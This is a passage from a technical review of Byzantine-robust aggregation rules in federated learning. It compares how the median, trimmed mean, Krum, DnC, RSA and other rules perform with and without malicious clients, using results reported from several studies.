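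Since then, researchers have tested larger groups of clients and attacks adapted to the aggregation rule. Attacks still succeed against larger groups. Fang and colleagues tested 1,000 clients, of which 20% were malicious and 30% took part in each round. Under the attack designed against these rules, the MNIST error was 27% for the trimmed mean and 38% for the median. The median did worse than the undefended plain mean, whose error was 30%.

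Pre-aggregation is a more important change. The 2023 experiments applied each rule directly to the updates, and Allouah and colleagues' tests of mixing on MNIST suggest that this disadvantaged the statistical rules on heterogeneous data. But heterogeneous data still weakens robust rules, which was the main finding of 2023, and most evidence still comes from small image datasets.

### Accuracy lost without an attack

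Most server operators will never know whether anyone is attacking, so it matters how well a robust rule performs when no one is. *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (Makris, Dousis and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods using ten clients, all honest. The methods included the coordinate-wise median and FedProx, which offers no protection against attackers.

| Dataset | Median, IID | FedProx, IID | Median, non-IID | FedProx, non-IID |
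|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.8% | 95.6% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.9% | 74.0% | 79.2% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 43.3% | 27.1% | 32.6% |

The median had the highest accuracy of all seven methods on Fashion-MNIST, so robustness doesn't always visibly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the median was 4 to 6 points behind FedProx. Training lasted only 25 rounds and CIFAR-10 accuracy was low for both methods, so the gap may partly reflect slower learning. Computing the median added little time, at most 0.025 seconds per round on the server, compared with about three seconds for client training.

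These data were only moderately heterogeneous. Li, Ngai and Voigt used much more heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data and one gradient per round. Without attackers, the plain mean reached 81.2% accuracy, while Krum and the median stayed at 10.0%, the level of random guessing.

The trimmed mean appears to avoid this loss in the study, with 81.0%, but probably because it was dropping no values. In all four MNIST settings without attackers, its accuracy equals the plain mean's to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if it were dropping any. A real server could safely keep every value only if it knew that nobody was attacking.

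Chen and colleagues measured the effect of dropping values by training on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and a trimmed mean, which removes the $\hat{f}$ largest and $\hat{f}$ smallest values. Any attackers sent random noise.

| Values dropped from each end ($\hat{f}$) | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, nearly even data | Four attackers, very uneven data | Four attackers, nearly even data |
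|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain mean) | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 (the median) | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

When there are no attackers, a rule set to tolerate four loses 2 points on nearly even data and 17 points on very uneven data. With 16 clients, dropping seven values from each end leaves the middle two, so the last row is the coordinate-wise median, which loses 22 points on very uneven data.

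Some loss is unavoidable for any rule with a guarantee. Chen and colleagues cite results from *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (2025), which studies training without Byzantine clients. In that case the trimmed mean reaches the lower bound on κ, which is $\hat{f}/(n-\hat{f})$. With $n = 16$ and $\hat{f} = 4$, κ is 0.33 for the trimmed mean, 0.78 for the median and 1 for the geometric median. A larger κ allows a larger error but doesn't guarantee one for every set of updates, so the median could still do well on Fashion-MNIST.

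### Guessing f too low or too high

In Chen and colleagues' experiments with four attackers, accuracy fell by 43 to 50 points when the server dropped three values instead of four. When it dropped five, accuracy fell by less than 5 points on very uneven data and hardly at all on nearly even data. When $f$ is uncertain, it is therefore safer to overestimate it.

Overestimating the number of attackers still reduces accuracy when clients' data differ a lot. With very uneven data and four attackers, dropping seven values instead of four lowers it by 11 points.

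In the table, the model trained on very uneven data with $\hat{f} = 4$ reached 54.6% with four attackers but 48.5% with none. This is probably because the attackers' large random noise fills many of the extreme positions on both sides. If the trimming removes all four noisy values for a parameter, it removes only four of the 12 honest values and averages the other eight. Without attackers, it removes eight of the 16 honest values. An attacker who stayed inside the honest range would not have this effect.

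These tests cover only one rule and one weak attack. Fang and colleagues tested FoundationFL on MNIST with an overestimate of the number of malicious clients, dropping 30 values from each end when only 10 of the 100 clients were malicious. The error was at most 7% under every untargeted attack. This doesn't contradict the losses that Chen and colleagues found, because the server had added 50 copies of one client's update and MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10.

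### When the plain mean wins

Under some attacks, the plain mean is more accurate than most robust rules. In a label-flipping attack, malicious clients train on wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol. With very heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data and one gradient per round, Li, Ngai and Voigt obtained these accuracies when five of 20 clients did this:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 68.0% |
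| Centred clipping | 67.8% |
| ClippedClustering | 64.5% |
| Krum, both medians and trimmed mean | 10.0% |

Peng, Li and Ling reach the same conclusion for label poisoning when clients' data are heterogeneous enough. The earlier example in which 51 honest clients send −1 and 50 send +1 helps explain why. The honest mean is about −0.01. If ten more clients with poisoned data also send −1, the plain mean moves to −0.10, an error of 0.09, while the median returns −1, an error of 0.99.

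The plain mean can have a smaller error than a robust rule when two conditions hold. The attackers' updates must be of ordinary size, as they are here because they come from real training on bad data, and the honest clients must differ so much that the robust rule itself makes a large error. If the ten attackers could send any value, sending −11 each would make the plain mean as bad as the median, and anything lower would make it worse than the median.

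When either condition fails, the plain mean can lose its advantage. On heterogeneous MNIST data with 50 local steps, its accuracy under label flipping was 87.0%, compared with 91.1% for the median and 93.0% for the trimmed mean. The plain mean also doesn't beat every alternative when clients differ strongly. When each client held four digits, Fang and colleagues measured error rates under label flipping of 27% for the plain mean, 31% for the trimmed mean, 32% for the median and 6% for GAS with a trimmed mean.

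A server can rely on the plain mean only if something other than the aggregation rule stops clients from sending arbitrary vectors. Secure hardware on the clients' devices could do this by running the training code and signing the result. Without such a safeguard, an attacker who can flip labels can usually also send noise. In several of these experiments, noise reduced the accuracy of models trained with the plain mean to that of random guessing.

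### Comparisons between the classes

Nearly all of these results compare statistical rules with one another or with rules outside the three classes. There is less evidence comparing the three classes with each other.

In tests by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, DnC beat the statistical rules on IID CIFAR-10 data but did far worse than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST when the attackers knew the honest updates.

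Shome and Eiers more recently tested their method CRAFT, which compresses each update on the server, measures how the compression distorts it, and gives less weight to updates with an unusual distortion. It then takes a weighted coordinate-wise median. They compared it with the mean, median, trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and DnC on three datasets under six attacks, with IID data and 9 malicious clients out of 25.

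In its designers' own tests, CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 points of the best method in the other 11. The comparison puts Bulyan at a disadvantage, because Bulyan needs at least 39 clients to tolerate nine attackers. It also leaves out the heterogeneous data on which DnC did worst.

The main evidence on regularisation-based rules is still Li, Xu and colleagues' 2018 comparison of RSA with Krum and both medians, along with Dong's 2026 tests of newer penalty methods.

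No experiment described so far compares RSA with DnC. The experiments by Fang and colleagues, by Al-Masri, and by Li, Ngai and Voigt included neither rule. Shome and Eiers included DnC but no regularisation-based rule. The ByzFL library has decomposition-based rules, but its paper lists no rule like RSA.

In separate papers, RSA did best on heterogeneous data with a linear model, and DnC did best on IID data with a neural network. The difference could come from the models or the attacks as easily as from the data, so these results don't show which rule is better for either kind of data.

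A useful test would run RSA and DnC on the same heterogeneous data, with a fixed group of clients to suit RSA. It would also tune RSA's penalty weight and DnC's guess for $f$ equally carefully, and include an attack that adapts to each rule.

A test comparing the classes should count communication the same way for every method. Parsa and colleagues count total communication rounds rather than training steps, because FedLAW needs a second round in each step.

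The table summarises the evidence for each class. The computation column shows how the server's work per round scales with the number of clients $n$ and the number of parameters $d$.

| Class | Computation | Information needed | Behaviour under heterogeneity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | About $nd$ for medians and clipping; $n^2 d$ for Krum and Bulyan | Usually individual updates, and often a guess for $f$ | Krum and the medians can fail without an attack; mixing helps | Strongest: many shared tests and error bounds, but rankings change with the attack |
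| Regularisation-based | About $nd$ for RSA | Clients' models, a penalty weight and clients that train on the new objective | RSA did well on MNIST with a linear model, but needs a larger penalty as clients differ more | Limited: few models and attacks; no test against decomposition-based rules among these experiments |
| Decomposition-based | About $n^2 d$ for DnC without sampling | Individual updates and a guess for $f$ | DnC failed on FEMNIST against fully informed attackers | Moderate on IID data, weak otherwise; no test against regularisation-based rules among these experiments |
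| Outside the three classes | About $nd$ for FLTrust, plus the server's own training; FedLAW adds a second communication round | Trusted data, client histories or losses that clients report | FLTrust depends on representative reference data; FoolsGold needs honest clients to differ | Mixed: mostly tests by each method's own designers |
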